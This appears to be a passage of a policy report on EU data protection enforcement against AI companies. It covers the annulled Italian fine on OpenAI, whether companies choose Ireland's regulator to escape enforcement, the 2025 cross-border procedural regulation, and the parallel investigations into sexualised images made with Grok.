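| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI registers a subsidiary in Ireland |
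| 26 January 2024 | The Garante formally charges OpenAI |
| 15 February 2024 | The DPC recognises the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI €15 million |
| 21 March 2025 | A Rome court suspends the fine, on condition that OpenAI guarantees payment |
| 18 March 2026 | The court annuls the whole decision |

The Garante fined OpenAI for violations that included training its models without an adequate legal basis, failing to report the March 2023 breach, and providing poor information and age checks. It also ordered a six-month publicity campaign. Because Ireland had become the lead authority, the Garante kept only the violations it considered finished. In December 2024 it announced that it had sent the file to Ireland to pursue any that had continued (Garante Privacy, *Chatgpt, the italian data protection authority closes the preliminary investigation*,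 2024).

The Rome court (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026) rejected this division without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority if a company sets up its main establishment before the first authority makes a final decision. The Garante pointed out that the opinion was mainly about continuing violations, but the judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". She added that if the answer depended on the type of violation, courts would have to examine the merits before they knew which authority was competent. She also noted that other authorities had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

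Her approach is tidy, but it may leave some conduct that no authority can punish. Christakis and Monga (2026) argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the court never showed how Ireland could gain power over violations that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. For example, OpenAI had 72 hours to report the breach after becoming aware of it, so if it knew on 20 March 2023, the deadline passed a day before its Irish subsidiary existed. The law firm ADVANT Nctm is more hopeful, writing in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the file "merely changes hands" and that Ireland will presumably deal with the charges.

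The Chinese developer DeepSeek has no EU establishment, so about a dozen European authorities are investigating it in parallel, by Christakis and Monga's count. Under the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could open a real office in one EU country and take every unfinished case away from the authorities in the others. A developer that switches between state and federal reporting rules during an incident poses a similar problem.

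EU lawmakers could prevent such transfers by letting an authority keep a case if it was competent when it served formal charges. Under that rule, Italy would have kept its case by a margin of 20 days. A new lead authority could still take over orders about the company's future conduct, where a single set of instructions matters most.

A court of first instance issued the ruling. *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (PPC Land, June 2026) reported that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court. Ireland announced three new inquiries in 2025, none concerning OpenAI.

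### Did companies choose Ireland for its regulator?

A company that moves to Dublin for low taxes or English-speaking staff isn't forum shopping, even if it likes the regulator there. Google and Facebook had opened offices in Dublin by 2009, nine years before the GDPR took effect, so they can't have gone there for its lead-authority rule. Even PPC Land, which is very critical of Ireland's enforcement, says the tax system attracted them.

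OpenAI's motives are harder to judge. It registered its Irish subsidiary six days before the Italian ban, so the ban can't have been the reason. But it made that subsidiary responsible for European users' data only in February 2024, after several countries had opened inquiries. ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* interpreted the change as an effort to reduce friction with regulators. That may well be right, but OpenAI could also have had one lead authority instead of thirty regulators by moving to Paris or Rome, so the change doesn't show that it wanted the Irish regulator in particular.

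A company that named Dublin as its base but made its decisions elsewhere would be better evidence of forum shopping. The privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik told ITPro that OpenAI makes its substantial design decisions at its American headquarters. Two days before Ireland recognised OpenAI's subsidiary, the European Data Protection Board issued an opinion that a central office in the EU counts as a main establishment only if it takes the decisions about data and can have them carried out. The Rome court treated the subsidiary as OpenAI's only EU establishment without examining who made those decisions.

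Whatever its motive, a company gains from choosing Ireland only if the Irish data protection authority is more lenient than those in other countries would be. The strongest evidence that it has been more lenient comes from cases in which other authorities objected to its draft decisions.

| Case | Ireland's draft | After the board's decision |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, information given to users (2021) | Fine of €30–50 million | €225 million |
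| Facebook and Instagram, targeted advertising (January 2023) | Fines of €46–59 million in total; Meta could rely on its contract with users | €390 million; Meta could not rely on the contract |
| Facebook, transfers of data to the United States (May 2023) | Order to stop the transfers; no fine | The same order, and €1.2 billion |

Ireland had imposed €4.04 billion in fines by the end of 2025. The cases in the table account for about 45% of that, but Ireland had proposed fines totalling at most €109 million in its draft decisions for those cases.

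Critics also say that Ireland is slow and collects very little of the money it imposes in fines. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) quotes the privacy group noyb as saying in 2025 that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had issued. noyb complained about Meta on the day the GDPR took effect in 2018. The board later told Ireland to widen its investigation into Meta's handling of sensitive data. Ireland challenged the instruction in court and lost in January 2025, nearly seven years after the complaint.

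Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) says in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that it can't collect a fine until a court confirms it. TikTok has appealed against its €530 million fine, and in 2025 the DPC collected only €125,000, from a Dublin education board. The collection rate therefore reflects appeals more than the regulator's willingness to punish. Other authorities had also agreed to the TikTok decision, so the European Data Protection Board didn't have to settle a dispute.

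The DPC's record on complaints is respectable but not impressive. Since 2018 it has been the lead authority for 1,927 cross-border complaints and has closed 1,519 of them, or 79%. But in 2025 it received 315 and closed 208, so its backlog grew. It reported 163 amicable settlements that year. A settlement may be the quickest way for someone to get an account deleted, but it rarely clarifies what the law requires in other cases.

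Fines are also uncommon elsewhere. According to PPC Land, authorities across Europe imposed them in only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023, and Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines totalling €47,000.

Ireland's DPC has also changed AI companies' practices without fining them. Meta paused its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts for almost a year after the DPC intervened, and resumed with stronger safeguards. In August 2024 the DPC went to the Irish High Court to stop X from using such posts to train xAI's chatbot, Grok, and X agreed to stop. In 2025 LinkedIn reduced the data it planned to train on after the DPC raised concerns.

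There is good evidence that Ireland's draft decisions were sometimes too mild, but only weak evidence that companies moved there because of it. The board also reduces what a company can gain from a mild regulator, since the other authorities can get a low fine raised. They have much less power over a slow regulator, because they can't object until there is a draft decision. A company choosing a regulator to avoid penalties would therefore benefit most from one with a long backlog.

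### The 2025 regulation on cross-border cases

EU Regulation 2025/2518, adopted in November 2025, sets deadlines for the lead authority's investigation, which previously had none. The authority normally has 15 months, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. Simpler cases have a limit of 12 months. The regulation also sets common criteria for accepting a complaint, which had varied from country to country (MediaLaws' *New EU Procedural Rules for Cross-Border Cases*), and creates a way to resolve some complaints early.

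The EU's new regulation on cross-border GDPR enforcement came into force in January 2026. According to the law firm Matheson, in *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*, its procedures cover only complaints lodged and investigations opened after 2 April 2027. They will therefore not speed up any Irish inquiry into ChatGPT's launch, or those into Grok that are already open.

In April 2025, the DPC opened one of those inquiries, into X's use of public posts to train Grok, and it was still gathering information at the end of the year. Under the new limits, it would have had until July 2026 to produce a draft, or July 2027 with the full extension. A company could still wait more than two years for a result, but the other authorities would know when to expect the draft.

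The regulation does not change how a company gets its lead authority. PPC Land has also reported concern that the regulation would create about ten types of procedure, which could give companies more to argue about. Deadlines still seem the right remedy, because delay is the problem the board has been least able to correct.

### The Grok image investigations

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to undress people in ordinary photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of sexualised images of children at 23,000 or more. By mid-February, at least six authorities had acted, most of them under different laws.

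| Authority | Law | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Online Safety Act | Did X protect people in the UK from illegal content? |
| California's Attorney General | State laws on sexual images, child abuse material and unfair business practices | Did xAI help people make or spread unlawful images? |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Did X assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok? |
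| UK Information Commissioner's Office | UK data protection law | Did the companies use people's data lawfully? |
| French prosecutors | Criminal law | Did anyone commit a crime? |
| Ireland's DPC | GDPR | Did X use Europeans' data lawfully and build in protection? |

The lead-authority rule worked as intended for the GDPR. The Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2026) opened one inquiry on behalf of people, including children, in all the countries that apply the GDPR, so X did not have to face thirty data protection investigations. The DPC told X about the inquiry on 16 February. It already had an open case on how X had trained Grok, so its staff knew something about the system.

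The rule chooses among authorities that enforce the same law, so it could not settle anything else in the table. The Commission has its own powers over very large platforms under the Digital Services Act, and French prosecutors don't need Ireland's permission to search an office in Paris. California was never part of the system, and Britain's data protection regulator is outside it because Britain has left the EU, although British law is still very similar.

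Some of this overlap was useful. A data protection authority can ask whether X had a lawful reason to process someone's photograph, but the Commission is better placed to ask whether X should have released the feature. California could also act directly against xAI, the American developer, while the Irish inquiry concerned X's European company. The drawback is that the same engineers may have had to explain the same filters to several governments.

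Coordination outside the GDPR was much looser. Ireland's DPC and its media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, signed a cooperation agreement in late 2025 and issued a joint statement on children's data. In September 2026, the media regulator then opened its own investigation of X over age checks under Ireland's Online Safety Code (Molloy, 2026, *Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code*). The authorities in the table do not appear to have agreed on a common lead or a single request for evidence.

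They also worked at different speeds. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation in October, and the Commission's case was apparently still open in early December, when an EU ban on AI tools that make such images took effect. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or should enforce those it has. A new rule can help if it closes a gap, but this ban also adds another enforcer, because the AI Office supervises AI systems built into very large platforms.

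ChatGPT, which the Commission has also designated under the Digital Services Act, could soon raise the same difficulty. If it leaked private conversations again, Ireland would lead on data protection and the Commission would lead on the risks of the service.

EU law reduces the risk that such parallel cases will contradict each other. In *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a competition authority deciding whether a company has broken the GDPR must consult the data protection authority in charge, and may not depart from a decision that authority has already made. The Commission and the DPC could sensibly follow the same practice over Grok. Ofcom and California's Attorney General have no such duty, so they would learn of the DPC's findings only if the DPC shared them or published its decision.
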